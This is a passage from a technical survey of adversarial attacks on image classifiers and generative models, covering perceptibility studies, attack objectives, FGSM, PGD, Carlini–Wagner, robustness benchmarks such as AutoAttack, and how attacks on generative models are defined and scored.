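These attacks produced a large LPIPS distance with a nearly invisible change. Someone attacking a classifier within an LPIPS budget would want the opposite, a visible change with a small LPIPS distance, and this experiment doesn't measure how easy that is. It does show that LPIPS can be badly wrong for images optimised against it, and an attack with an LPIPS budget produces its images that way.

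### What people see at the usual budgets

The one-second comparisons in *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* included L∞ attacks at three budgets. The last column below shows how often people would have been right if half of all pairs had been identical, calculated using the 4.1% false-alarm rate. Guessing would give 50%.

| L∞ budget | PSNR if every value moves by the full budget | Pairs called different | Correct if half the pairs were identical |
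| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2/255 | 42.1 dB | 7% | 51% |
| 4/255 | 36.1 dB | 11% | 53% |
| 8/255 | 30.1 dB | 39% | 67% |

People were thus close to guessing at 4/255 but clearly better than that at 8/255.

In *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy*, Redgrave and Czajka (2025) showed 330 people 50 bird photographs each, one at a time, and asked whether each photograph had been perturbed. People almost always missed perturbations of 1/255, but they spotted most of those at 4/255 and more than 80% at 8/255. Redgrave and Czajka conclude that attacks at 8/255 may be too noticeable to count as truly successful, and that smaller perturbations deserve more attention.

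The task probably explains much of the difference between 39% and more than 80% at the same budget. Redgrave and Czajka told people what to look for and first showed them examples of clean and perturbed images, including one at 8/255. The 50 photographs were ten birds in five versions each, so people could also learn what a particular bird looked like without the pattern. The two studies also used different photographs and attacked different networks, so we can't tell how much each factor contributed.

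Detection rates also mean little without the false alarm rate. Four out of five photographs in the bird survey were perturbed, so someone who answered "perturbed" every time would have detected every attack and been right 80% of the time. People who flag 80% of altered images can plainly see the change if they flag only 10% of clean ones, but they are mostly guessing if they flag 75% of clean ones. Redgrave and Czajka plot the rate for clean images but don't state it in the text.

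Each of these experiments therefore answers a slightly different question:

| Study | What people saw | What they had to do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sharif and colleagues | One image, shown at three sizes | Choose a label |
| Sen and colleagues | The original, then a growing change | Stop at the first visible difference |
| *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* | Original and altered image, one second each | Say "same" or "different" |
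| Redgrave and Czajka | One image at a time, after a warning and examples | Say whether it was perturbed |

The right test conditions depend on who might notice the perturbation. A content moderator usually has little time and no original for comparison, so the closest test would be a brief look at a single image, with no warning that it may have been altered. An artist deciding whether to publish a protected painting can switch between the original and protected versions for as long as they like. A perturbation that the moderator misses could therefore still be visible to the artist. A claim of imperceptibility is incomplete without the type of comparison, the viewing time, what viewers knew beforehand and how often they flagged clean images.

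Researchers who work on protective perturbations disagree about which budget to use. Xu, Kamath and colleagues (2025) say in *An h-Space Based Adversarial Attack for Protection Against Few-Shot Personalization* that earlier methods used L∞ budgets of 32/255 and about 25/255, which make the noise easy to see. They chose 4/255 for their own method and describe noise at that level as imperceptible. That description fits the one-second comparisons better than the bird survey, where most people spotted the noise.

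### Changes without a norm

Some attacks recolour a wall or redraw part of a picture, and put no limit on the size of the change to the pixels. Such "unrestricted" attacks rely entirely on the result looking natural, so only people can judge whether they succeed. Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues (2025), in *SCOOTER*, provide a standard procedure for this. People rate how modified an image looks, and the attack counts as imperceptible if

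|average rating of altered images − average rating of real images| ≤ Δ.

They set the tolerance Δ at 0.2 points on the rating scale. A small study can easily miss a difference that exists, so under this definition researchers have to show that any difference is within this tolerance, not just report that they found none.

The comparison with real images accounts for false alarms. Many ImageNet photographs are old, badly lit or low in resolution, so people may suspect tampering where there was none. An altered image only has to look as genuine as the real photographs from the same collection.

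The procedure also requires participants to pass a colour-blindness test, since many of these attacks change colours, and then to show that they understand the task. In a study with 346 participants, Fazlija and colleagues tested three attacks that change colours and three that use diffusion models, a type of image generator. None of the six met the standard. OpenAI's GPT-4o consistently flagged the altered images from only four of the six attacks, so it can serve as a first filter but cannot replace people.

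### Perturbations that influence people

Noticing a change is different from being influenced by it. Sharif and colleagues cite a 2018 experiment by Elsayed and colleagues in which adversarial examples misled people as well as neural networks. The participants had limited time to look, and the perturbations were larger than those in most attacks, so the experiment doesn't show that perturbations of the usual size influence people who can look without a time limit.

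The visibility studies don't test whether a perturbation might make people slightly more likely to choose one label over another without their noticing anything odd. A "same or different" test measures whether people can detect a change, while a label test like the one by Sharif and colleagues picks up an influence only if it is strong enough to change the answer. Testing for a weaker influence would require a forced choice between two labels, with random noise of the same size as a comparison, because noise alone can make people less accurate.

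## What attacks on classifiers aim for

A budget limits how far an attacker may change an image, but the attacker must also decide what counts as success. *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings* (Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues, 2015) lists four goals. In the table, pᵧ is the probability that the classifier gives to the correct label y, f is the label it picks, and t is a wrong label the attacker has chosen.

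| Goal | The attack succeeds if | What the attacker optimises |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Lower confidence | pᵧ(x + δ) falls below a chosen threshold | Maximise −ln pᵧ(x + δ) |
| Any wrong label | f(x + δ) ≠ y | Maximise −ln pᵧ(x + δ) |
| A chosen wrong label, on any input | f(x′) = t for some x′ | Minimise −ln pₜ(x′) |
| A chosen wrong label, on a given input | f(x + δ) = t | Minimise −ln pₜ(x + δ) |

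Lowering a classifier's confidence can be enough for an attacker if the system acts only on confident answers. An attacker who may submit any input has no original image to stay close to, so there is no perturbation to measure. Papernot and colleagues cite an image of noise, made by Nguyen and colleagues, that a network confidently labelled as a television. Later papers usually call an attack untargeted if any wrong label will do, and targeted if the attacker wants the classifier to give a chosen label to a given image.

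Some classifiers label every pixel of a picture, for example to mark the road, vehicles and pedestrians for a self-driving car. *The Attack Generator* (Assion, Schlicht and colleagues, 2019) describes further goals for attacks on these classifiers. The attacker may want the output to show an empty street whatever the camera records, or to leave out only the pedestrians. The attacker could also make pedestrians smaller in the output, so that they seem further away.

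Making a classifier output a chosen label requires a larger change to the image than causing any wrong label. Carlini and Wagner attacked Inception v3, a network that classifies ImageNet photographs, and succeeded on every image. The average L2 size of the change was 0.32 for any wrong label, 0.96 for a random label and 2.22 for the hardest of 100 labels. Spread over the 268,203 values in each image, a change of 2.22 amounts to about one step per value on the 0-to-255 scale.

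### Why the label needs a stand-in

A classifier's label is a step function of the image, staying the same under most tiny changes and jumping at the decision boundary. Because the label has no useful gradient, an attacker has to use a loss that changes smoothly instead.

The losses in the table are all forms of cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of a label's probability. Carlini and Wagner preferred a margin loss, which uses the classifier's raw scores. These scores, called logits, are the numbers that softmax turns into probabilities. If Zᵢ is the logit of label i, the margin loss for a target t is

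m(x′) = max(largest Zᵢ(x′) with i ≠ t, minus Zₜ(x′), −κ).

The attacker minimises m. With κ = 0, m reaches zero once the target class's score equals the highest score among the other classes, and the search can then focus on shrinking the perturbation. With a higher κ, the search continues until the target's score leads by κ. Cross-entropy has no such stopping point, because it keeps falling as the classifier becomes more confident in the target.

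The two losses also behave differently when a classifier is very confident. Suppose the logits are 25 for "panda" and 5 for "gibbon", with all other labels far behind. The probability of "gibbon" is about two billionths. The slope of −ln pᵧ with respect to the panda logit is the same size, and the 32-bit arithmetic that most networks use rounds it to zero. The difference between the logits, which is 20, still shrinks by one for every point that the panda logit loses.

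This difference was enough to break defensive distillation, a well-known defence that trains a second network on the probabilities a first one produces. The defence had cut the success rate of existing attacks from 95% to 0.5%. Carlini and Wagner found that it did this by inflating the logits, whose average total size rose from 5.8 to 482. The gradients of the probabilities then rounded to zero, so older attacks had no direction to follow. Attacks using the margin loss succeeded on every image.

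Carlini and Wagner compared seven losses on an ordinary network for handwritten digits. With random target labels, attacks using cross-entropy and the margin loss both succeeded every time, but the average L2 change was 4.35 with cross-entropy and 3.47 with the margin loss. When the margin loss was computed from probabilities instead of logits, the attack succeeded only 44% of the time.

### The fast gradient sign method

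The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) produced the 2014 panda image in a single step. It is fast because it calculates the gradient with just one backward pass through the network. It then moves every value by ε in the direction that raises the loss, and clips any result below 0 or above 1 to that limit.

In a targeted attack, the attacker changes the input x in the direction that lowers the loss L for the target label t: x′ = x − ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, t)). *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) describes this version as one step of gradient descent on this loss.

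A linear model with three inputs and two labels, A and B, is small enough to work through by hand. Let its score be

s = 2x₁ − 3x₂ + x₃ − 0.4.

The model predicts A if the score s is positive, and the probability of A is 1/(1 + e^(−s)). The input (0.5, 0.2, 0.4) has the correct label A, and its score is 1.0 − 0.6 + 0.4 − 0.4 = 0.4. The probability of A is therefore 59.9%, and the loss is −ln 0.599, or 0.513.

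The gradient of this loss is −(1 − 0.599) times the weights (2, −3, 1), which gives (−0.80, 1.20, −0.40). The attacker shifts each input by ε = 0.1 in the direction of its gradient's sign, lowering x₁ to 0.4, raising x₂ to 0.3 and lowering x₃ to 0.3. The new score is 0.8 − 0.9 + 0.3 − 0.4 = −0.2, so the model picks B.

| Change | Input | Score | Probability of A | Loss | Label |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
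| None | (0.5, 0.2, 0.4) | 0.4 | 59.9% | 0.513 | A |
| FGSM, ε = 0.05 | (0.45, 0.25, 0.35) | 0.1 | 52.5% | 0.644 | A |
| FGSM, ε = 0.1 | (0.4, 0.3, 0.3) | −0.2 | 45.0% | 0.798 | B |
| All values lowered by 0.1 | (0.4, 0.1, 0.3) | 0.4 | 59.9% | 0.513 | A |

With the smaller budget, the attack lowers the model's confidence but doesn't change the label. The label changes once ε reaches 0.4/6, or about 0.067, because each unit of budget lowers the score by 2 + 3 + 1 = 6. Lowering all three values by 0.1 is as large a change under the L∞ norm as the successful attack, but the three effects on the score cancel out.

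As derived earlier, one step is the best possible attack on a linear model. In a neural network, the slopes change as the image changes, so a long step in the initial direction can fail. Early networks were still easy to fool with one step. Goodfellow and colleagues report an error rate of 87.15% on CIFAR-10 at ε = 0.1, and the network gave its wrong labels an average probability of 96.6%. The method is much weaker when the attacker wants a particular label. Carlini and Wagner tried many values of ε against Inception v3 with random target labels, and the method succeeded on only 2% of images.

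### Projected gradient descent

Kurakin and colleagues soon replaced the single large step with several small ones. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, added random starting points and studied the result, projected gradient descent (PGD), in detail. Each step is

xₖ₊₁ = Π(xₖ + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, xₖ, y))),

where α is the step size and Π is the projection back into the budget. Despite the name, the attack climbs the loss. It is a descent on the loss's negative. In full, an attack under the L∞ norm goes like this:

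1. Start from a random point within the budget around the original image.
2. Move every value by α in the direction that raises the loss.
3. Move any value that has left the budget back to the nearest allowed value. If a pixel value was originally 100 and the budget is 8, a value of 110 becomes 108.
4. Repeat the step and the projection a fixed number of times, with a new gradient each time.
5. Restart from other random points, and count a success if any of the runs succeeds.

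Mądry and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network on PGD examples and then attacked it in several ways, always with a budget of 8/255:

| Attack | Accuracy of the same network |
| --- | --- |
| None | 87.3% |
| FGSM | 56.1% |
| PGD, 7 steps | 50.0% |
| PGD, 20 steps | 45.8% |
| PGD with the margin loss, 30 steps | 46.8% |

Testing this network only with FGSM would have overestimated its accuracy under attack by at least ten percentage points. FGSM is also a poor basis for training, because networks trained on FGSM examples with large perturbation budgets learned to handle that narrow set of changes and had no resistance to PGD.

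An attack that tries to maximize a loss can stop at a local maximum that is lower than others nearby. To test how much this matters, Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of several test images. The runs ended far apart but reached very similar losses. They conjectured that no attack relying only on gradients would do much better than PGD, though they accepted that isolated higher maxima might exist. The conjecture has held up well for their own network. RobustBench, the public ranking, lists a CIFAR-10 network from their paper at 44.04% accuracy under a newer and stronger set of attacks.

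### The Carlini–Wagner attack

FGSM and PGD take a budget and look for damage within it. Carlini and Wagner's attack, from 2016, takes a target label and looks for the smallest change that produces it. The L2 version minimises

‖δ‖₂² + c · m(x + δ),

where m is the margin loss. Here the weight c multiplies the loss, whereas in Szegedy and colleagues' formula it multiplied the size of the change. The attack has four stages:

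1. Write each pixel value as (tanh(w) + 1)/2. Since tanh always lies between −1 and 1, the pixel value stays between 0 and 1 whatever w is.
2. For a given c, minimise the sum by gradient descent on w.
3. If the result has the target label, try a smaller c. If it doesn't, try a larger one.
4. Round the values to whole steps on the 0-to-255 scale. If the rounding undoes the attack, adjust one value at a time until the target label returns.

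In their tests, Carlini and Wagner tried 20 values of c and ran 10,000 gradient descent steps for each. They also suggest starting the descent from several random points near the image.

The tanh substitution avoids problems with clipping. Many optimisers carry momentum from one step to the next, and clipping a value after each step disrupts this. If the attacker instead builds the clipping into the loss, the loss has a slope of zero for any value past the limit, so the value can get stuck there.

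The choice of c matters because it sets the balance between the loss and the size of the change. For one of the weaker losses, the average gradient was about one millionth near the original image and about one half at the closest adversarial example. A value of c large enough to start that search was then far too large later on, and the search ignored the size of the change. The margin loss keeps the two terms in better balance.

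The L∞ and L0 norms need different procedures. The L∞ norm depends only on the largest change, so a search that reduces it tends to shrink one change while another grows to become the largest. Carlini and Wagner instead penalise every change above a threshold, and lower the threshold by 10% whenever all the changes are below it. For L0, they run the L2 attack repeatedly, each time excluding the pixel that contributed least from further changes, until the attack fails.

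Their L0 and L2 attacks needed between a tenth and half of the distortion of earlier methods. The gain under L∞ was small. For random targets on CIFAR-10, the average distortion was 0.013, compared with 0.014 for repeated gradient-sign steps, and both methods always succeeded.

Today the name "C&W" often refers to an attack run within a fixed perturbation budget. Mądry and colleagues used it for PGD with the margin loss, and *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) likewise reports accuracy under a 30-step "C&W" attack with an L∞ limit. These results measure accuracy within the budget, not the smallest distance to an adversarial example.

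### How researchers count success

The attack success rate is the share of attacked images on which the attack achieves its goal. Accuracy under attack, or robust accuracy, is the share of all test images that the classifier still labels correctly. A minimum-distance attack searches for the smallest successful perturbation of each image, and the median size of the perturbations it finds is a third measure.

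Suppose a test set has five images. The classifier gets one wrong before any change is made, and the smallest changes that fool it on the other four have sizes 0.01, 0.03, 0.05 and 0.20.

| Budget | Success rate on the four correct images | Accuracy under attack |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0% | 80% |
| 0.02 | 25% | 60% |
| 0.04 | 50% | 40% |
| 0.06 | 75% | 20% |

The classifier is the same in every row. A larger budget includes every change that a smaller one allows, so raising the budget cannot lower the true success rate or raise the accuracy. The median is 0.04 at any budget, but it does not show that one image is far more robust than the rest.

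Accuracy under attack can fall sharply as the perturbation limit increases. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) reports that one type of network trained with PGD had an accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 of 46.95% at a limit of 8/255, 22.29% at 16/255 and 11.48% at 32/255.

Even at a fixed budget, the result depends on which images are counted. If the image in the example that was misclassified before the attack counts as a success requiring zero change, the median change falls to 0.03. Carlini and Wagner avoided this problem on ImageNet by attacking only photographs that Inception v3 had labelled correctly.

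Averages can also mislead when an attack sometimes fails, because they cover only the successes. The probability-based margin that succeeded on 44% of digits had an average change of 3.22, compared with 3.47 for the logit-based margin, which succeeded on every image. A median that treats each failure as an infinitely large change avoids this distortion, provided the attack succeeds on more than half of the images.

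Attacks without a norm budget need another measure besides the success rate. *Score-based Black-box Attack via Adversarial Condition Guided Diffusion Model* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports a measure of image quality with each accuracy figure. Its attack cut the average accuracy of eleven ImageNet classifiers to 12.1%, compared with 17.7% for the strongest earlier method tested. The attack is untargeted, but it uses the targeted loss to aim for the most likely wrong label at each query.

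### Perturbations that work more than once

The attacks described so far compute a new perturbation for each image. A universal attack uses one perturbation that fools the classifier on all or most inputs (Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues, 2019, *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning*). The attacker can look for this perturbation by raising the classifier's average loss over many images.

Perturbations computed on one model can also transfer to others. In *Latent Transfer Attack*, Shaar, Shaulov and colleagues (2026) computed perturbations on ResNet-50, a convolutional network, with a target budget of 16/255. These perturbations succeeded against ViT-B/16, a transformer with a very different design, on 71.3% of images, compared with 49.5% for the best earlier method.

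Adversarial training greatly weakens attacks transferred from ordinary networks. Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network kept at least 85.6% accuracy against perturbations computed on a normally trained copy. Its accuracy fell to 45.8% when they computed the perturbations on the network itself.

### Accuracy under attack in 2026

The standard robustness test is now AutoAttack, which combines four attacks. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size, one with cross-entropy and one with a rescaled margin loss. The third, FAB, searches for the smallest successful change. The fourth, Square, uses no gradients; it changes random squares of the image and keeps the changes that bring it closer to being misclassified. An image counts as correctly classified only if the classifier gets it right under all four attacks.

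| Test | Network | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under AutoAttack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10, L∞ of 8/255 | Undefended | 94.78% | 0.0% |
| CIFAR-10, L∞ of 8/255 | Mądry and colleagues, 2017 | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| CIFAR-10, L∞ of 8/255 | Bartoldson and colleagues, 2024 | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| ImageNet, L∞ of 4/255 | ConvNeXt-L, adversarially trained | 78.8% | 60.1% |
| ImageNet, L∞ of 4/255 | Swin-L, adversarially trained | 79.7% | 62.3% |

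The CIFAR-10 figures come from RobustBench as of April 2026. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (June 2026) still lists the network by Bartoldson and colleagues first. The ImageNet figures come from *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) and are based on a sample of 1,000 photographs, so each has a margin of error of about three percentage points. *VanillaBench* (2026) found accuracies under AutoAttack of 26% to 64% for robust ImageNet networks at the same budget, so Swin-L is close to the top. The ImageNet budget is half the CIFAR-10 one, and the two sets of figures are not comparable.

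The best accuracy on CIFAR-10 has risen by about 30 percentage points since 2017, but the leading network still fails on more than a quarter of images. Its clean accuracy is only about one point below that of the undefended network, but this gap understates the loss because the undefended network is much smaller and was trained without the 300 million synthetic images that the leader used. When *VanillaBench* compared robust CIFAR-10 networks with undefended ones of the same design, the robust ones were 4.8 to 7.8 points less accurate on clean images.

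### Why evaluation is still hard

Some defences, such as defensive distillation, hide or distort the gradient without removing the model's errors, which researchers call gradient masking. Wiyatno and colleagues recount that several defences accepted at a leading conference in 2018 relied on gradient masking, and that other researchers got around them shortly after the acceptance decisions.

AutoAttack catches many such cases, but RobustBench also records cases where stronger attacks lowered the accuracy AutoAttack had measured. One entry was the leading CIFAR-10 network with an added operation that suppresses small variations in its internal values. AutoAttack measured its accuracy at 75.28%, which would have been a record. An attack that calculated gradients using a smooth approximation of the added operation lowered this to 73.10%, slightly below the original network's accuracy. Another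 defence's accuracy fell from 71.28% to 64.20% when testers added perturbations computed on the network it was built from.

No single attack is a reliable test either. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) tested a face-recognition network with a defence meant to protect the privacy of its training data. With a perturbation budget of 0.031, about 8/255, the network kept 88.8% accuracy under Square, 16.9% under FAB and 0.9% under each version of PGD. It classified no image correctly under all four attacks. Square, a gradient-free search, missed nearly all the errors that the gradient attacks found. Testers usually worry about the opposite case, in which gradient attacks miss errors that a gradient-free search would find.

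*Auto-ART* (2026) describes software that tries to catch these problems automatically. Before the main test, it checks for signs of gradient masking, such as a large gap between white-box and black-box results. It then attacks under the L1, L2 and L∞ norms, since a network that resists changes under one norm may be weak under another. These checks can reveal a suspicious result, but someone may still have to design an attack for the specific defence, as the testers did for the two RobustBench entries.

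Thorough testing also takes a lot of computation, because a single adversarial example can require dozens of passes through the network. To save computing time, *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* used a quarter of the CIFAR-10 test images and only part of AutoAttack. Its accuracies under attack were about half a percentage point higher than those on RobustBench, a difference nearly as large as the gap between the top two networks in the ranking.

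## How an attack on a generative model is defined

A generative model has no label for an attack to change, and its output can be anything from slightly worse to useless. The glossary by Wiyatno and colleagues defines adversarial robustness as resisting misclassification, so that definition can't be used to score a generative model. In *Adversarial Images for Variational Autoencoders*, Tabacof, Tavares and Valle (2016) point out that there is no clear-cut criterion for when a reconstruction has failed.

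An attack on a generative model has to be defined by how far it moves the output, and from what reference point. Camuto, Willetts and colleagues (2020), in *Towards a Theoretical Understanding of the Robustness of Variational Autoencoders*, studied networks that compress an image into a short code and rebuild the image from it. They note that any change to the input of such a network changes its output, so a definition that counted every change as a failure would be too broad.

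### The untargeted and targeted goals

Let G be the model and D a distance between two outputs. An untargeted attack pushes the output away from a reference output r:

maximise D(G(x + δ), r) subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε.

A targeted attack pulls the output towards an image t that the attacker has chosen:

minimise D(G(x + δ), t) subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε.

Ruiz, Bargal and Sclaroff (2020), in *Disrupting Deepfakes*, used both forms to protect photographs of faces from editing software. They wanted the edited picture to look so damaged that nobody would trust it. One of the networks they attacked was StarGAN, which changes features such as hair colour. The table shows how far its output was from its clean output, the edit it would have made without the perturbation.

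| What the attack aimed for | L2 distance after one step | After repeated steps |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Far from the clean output | 0.335 | 1.574 |
| Far from the original photograph | 0.319 | 1.444 |
| Close to a white image | 0.362 | 0.694 |
| Close to random noise | 0.409 | 0.532 |
| Close to a black image | 0.336 | 0.335 |

With repeated steps, the untargeted attacks did far more damage by this measure. The attack in the first row had an advantage because it maximised the quantity the table reports.

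In another experiment, the target output was the original photograph. The perturbation made a network that changes facial expressions return the photograph almost unchanged, reducing the L2 distance between input and output from 0.0215 to as little as 0.000017. Such an output looks normal but lacks the edit the user wanted.

### Choosing the reference

The reference for an untargeted attack is usually the clean output G(x) or the ground truth y, the output that a perfect model would give. The choice resembles the one between the prediction-change and corrupted-instance definitions for classifiers. (Ruiz and colleagues call the clean output the "ground-truth output", so the term needs checking in each paper.)

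Suppose a pixel's true brightness is 0.50 and the clean reconstruction gives 0.55. One perturbation moves the output to 0.65 and another moves it to 0.45. Both shift the output by 0.10, but the first triples the error relative to the true value, from 0.05 to 0.15, while the second leaves it at 0.05. Under the L2 norm, the attacked output's distance from the clean output and its distance from the truth differ by at most the model's error on the clean input, ‖G(x) − y‖₂. The choice between these two measures therefore matters most for inaccurate models and weak attacks.

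Anyone who can run the model can get its clean output, while the ground truth may not exist. For example, no true picture shows what a person would look like with different hair. Using the clean output as the reference causes a small technical problem, because the output and the reference are identical before the attack starts. Their squared distance and its gradient are both zero, so the first step has no direction. A random starting point, as in PGD, avoids this. *RAPID* (2026), a defence meant to stop others from training copies of text-to-image models, instead relies on the randomness of its encoder, which gives slightly different codes even for identical images.

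The original input can also serve as the reference. For StarGAN, this worked nearly as well as using the clean output and required one fewer run of the model.

### Distance and similarity

The two goals are easy to get backwards because distance measures such as MSE rise as two images grow apart, while similarity measures such as SSIM and PSNR fall. Buğday and colleagues write of minimising similarity to the reference and list both MSE and SSIM as measures of it. But minimising MSE would bring the output closer to the reference, which suits a targeted attack but defeats an untargeted one.

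| Goal | With a distance, such as MSE | With a similarity, such as SSIM |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Untargeted, away from r | Maximise | Minimise |
| Targeted, towards t | Minimise | Maximise |

In *On the Adversarial Robustness of Generative Autoencoders in the Latent Space*, Lu and Chen (2023) likewise allow D to be a "distance or similarity" in a formula that maximises D. If D were SSIM, a similarity measure, maximising it would preserve the clean output. Their experiments used MSE, a distance, so their results are unaffected.

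### Output change relative to input change

A model that does its job should respond to its input. The simplest example is the identity map, G(x) = x, which returns every image as it came. It copies images perfectly, and its output changes by exactly δ under any attack. A model that always returned the same grey square would never change at all, but it would be useless. To tell a fault from a faithful response, one can divide the change in the output by the change in the input:

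A = ‖G(x + δ) − G(x)‖₂ / ‖δ‖₂.

This amplification ratio is 1 for the identity map and 0 for the grey square. A ratio well above 1 means the model has magnified the perturbation.

Chen and Ma (2021), in *Towards Robust Neural Image Compression*, measured this amplification in decibels. Their measure, ΔPSNR, is the PSNR between the original and perturbed inputs minus the PSNR between the corresponding outputs. If input and output have the same number of values, ΔPSNR equals 20 log₁₀ A. They attacked 13 versions of eight neural compressors, with perturbations that left the input at a PSNR of 40 dB. The average ΔPSNR ranged from 10.2 to 20.6 dB, which means the compressors amplified the perturbations by a factor of 3.2 to 10.7. They tended to shrink random noise of the same size.

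An earlier measure divided the input's PSNR by the output's. Chen and Ma rejected it because it depends on the size of the perturbation even for a linear network. If a network always lowers the PSNR by 10 dB, the quotient is 40/30 = 1.33 for an input at 40 dB and 60/50 = 1.2 for an input at 60 dB, although the difference is 10 dB in both cases.

*Exploring adversarial robustness of JPEG AI* (2024) uses the name ΔPSNR for another quantity. With C for the compressor and x′ for the altered image, it is

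PSNR(x, C(x)) − PSNR(x′, C(x′)).

This formula compares each output with its own input, so it measures how much worse the compressor reproduces the altered image than the original. Suppose a compressor normally reproduces images at 30 dB, and an attack that alters the input at 40 dB adds another error of 30 dB to the output. Chen and Ma's formula gives 10 dB. The input-output comparison gives only about 3 dB if the two errors are unrelated, because the total squared error has doubled. Figures under the two definitions are therefore not comparable.

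The ratio also depends on where the attacker makes the change. *Improving Robustness of Deep-Learning-Based Image Reconstruction* (2020) gives an example that amounts to a scanner that records two numbers but multiplies the second by a small factor s. An exact reconstruction must therefore divide the second measurement by s. Changing the object's second number by ε changes the reconstruction by ε, but adding ε to the scanner's measurement of that number changes the reconstruction by ε/s, or 100ε when s is 0.01. The reconstruction is perfect on clean data, so its high amplification comes from the scanner and not from a mistake in the model.

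The ratio also depends on the sizes of the input and output. An upscaler that copies each pixel into a two-by-two block doubles the L2 size of every change, although the picture looks the same. In such cases, the average change per value is a fairer basis for the ratio.

### Models with random outputs

Many generative models draw random numbers as they run, so the same input can give different outputs. A perturbation that ruins one output may do nothing to the next. If ω stands for the random numbers, the untargeted goal becomes an average over them:

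maximise E[D(G(x + δ, ω), r)] subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε.

Tabacof and colleagues estimated such averages from 100 samples for each result.

The average distance an attack moves the output can hide how reliable the attack is. An attack that moves the output by 10 in a tenth of the runs and otherwise has no effect has the same average, 1, as an attack that moves it by 1 every time. Camuto and colleagues instead test whether the output is more likely than not to stay within a radius R of the clean output. With R = 0.5, the model passes this test against the first attack, which has no effect in 90% of runs, but not against the second, which always moves the output outside the radius. *Certifiably Robust Variational Autoencoders* (Barrett, Camuto and colleagues, 2021) lets the tester require any probability, such as 99%, in place of "more likely than not".

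The radius has to allow for the model's normal variation between runs. If two runs on the same clean image typically differ by 3, a difference of 3 after an attack is no evidence of damage. A tester can measure this variation first, or use the same random numbers for the clean and attacked runs.

An attacker may also not know what someone will ask the model to do. Ruiz and colleagues faced this problem because a photograph's owner cannot know which expression an editor will choose. A perturbation computed for the wrong facial movement disrupted 45.7% of edits. Averaging over the possible movements at every step raised this to 53.8%, and cycling through them one at a time raised it to 75.6%. Cycling also did better than computing the perturbation for the correct movement, which disrupted 68.7%.

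### Where to draw the line

An attack's success rate depends on the threshold for counting an image as disrupted. Ruiz and colleagues compared damaged images with their scores and set the threshold at an L2 distance of 0.05, where they judged that the distortion became very noticeable. Under repeated steps, StarGAN's average distance was about 30 times the threshold, and every image counted as disrupted. For the network that changes expressions, the average was 0.046, and 34.9% of images counted. A slightly different threshold could change this network's success rate considerably but would not affect StarGAN's.

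Tabacof and colleagues found that in targeted attacks, getting the output closer to the target took a roughly proportional increase in the perturbation, with no natural threshold at which the output suddenly collapsed. They found the same trade-off in a classifier's logits. The sudden change in the classifier's confidence came from the softmax step, which image outputs don't have.

Lu and Chen plot output quality against attack strength and compare the areas defined by the curves to avoid relying on a single threshold. This uses more of the evidence, but the areas still depend on the range of strengths and the quality measure chosen.

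### When the average misses the damage

Suppose an attack makes a model draw a false line in a greyscale image of 320 by 320 pixels. The line covers 50 pixels, each off by 0.5, half of the full range. The squared errors add up to 50 × 0.25 = 12.5. Dividing this by the 102,400 pixels in the image gives an MSE of 0.000122, which corresponds to a PSNR of 39.1 dB. An error of 8/255 in every pixel gives only 30.1 dB, as calculated earlier.

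| Error in a 320 × 320 image | MSE | PSNR |
| --- | --- | --- |
| False line, 50 pixels off by 0.5 | 0.000122 | 39.1 dB |
| Every pixel off by 8/255 | 0.000984 | 30.1 dB |

The line's PSNR is nine decibels better than the other error's. Yet a doctor might take the line for a tear or a fracture, while the other error could be just a slight brightening of the whole picture. An attacker who maximises MSE would prefer the brightening. The line's PSNR is 6 dB when measured over only its own 50 pixels, so Buğday and colleagues score the region of their false line separately from the rest of the image.

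A search for the greatest distance can miss the outputs most likely to mislead someone. *On instabilities of deep learning in image reconstruction* (2019) describes a worst-case perturbation that made an MRI network produce an image so distorted that a clinician could dismiss it as physically impossible. Stopping the search early gave smaller perturbations, which caused artefacts that may be harder to recognise as false.

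### What attacks optimise in practice

An attacker's goal, such as deceiving a viewer, usually cannot be written as a formula. Attacks therefore optimise a substitute that can, and most use one of four.

| Stand-in | What the attack changes | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Output distance | The finished image | Slow to compute, and can miss small but important details |
| Latent distance | The internal code made from the input | The change may not survive into the output |
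| Training loss | The error that training taught the model to reduce | A higher loss may leave the output intact |
| A judge's verdict | The label that a classifier or person gives the output | An attack can fool a classifier without achieving its goal |

Comparing outputs is the most direct method, but each step requires a full run of the model. Kos, Fischer and Song (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Generative Models*, needed 734 seconds to make 1,000 altered digits by comparing outputs, and 236 seconds by comparing latent representations. Results conflict on which works better. Tabacof and colleagues found that aiming at the output only blurred it, so they attacked the latent representation instead. Ruiz and colleagues distorted StarGAN's output more by attacking it directly (an L2 distortion of 1.365) than by attacking any of the 11 internal layers they tried (0.817 at best).

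An untargeted attack on the latent representation needs a hard limit on the size of the perturbation. Kos and colleagues tried to maximise the latent distance with only a penalty on the size of the change, and the search normally failed to produce a reasonable image because the distance could always grow. For targeted attacks, *RAPID* argues that there may be no allowed perturbation that reaches the target code. It also warns that a change in the code may not persist through the rest of the autoencoder.

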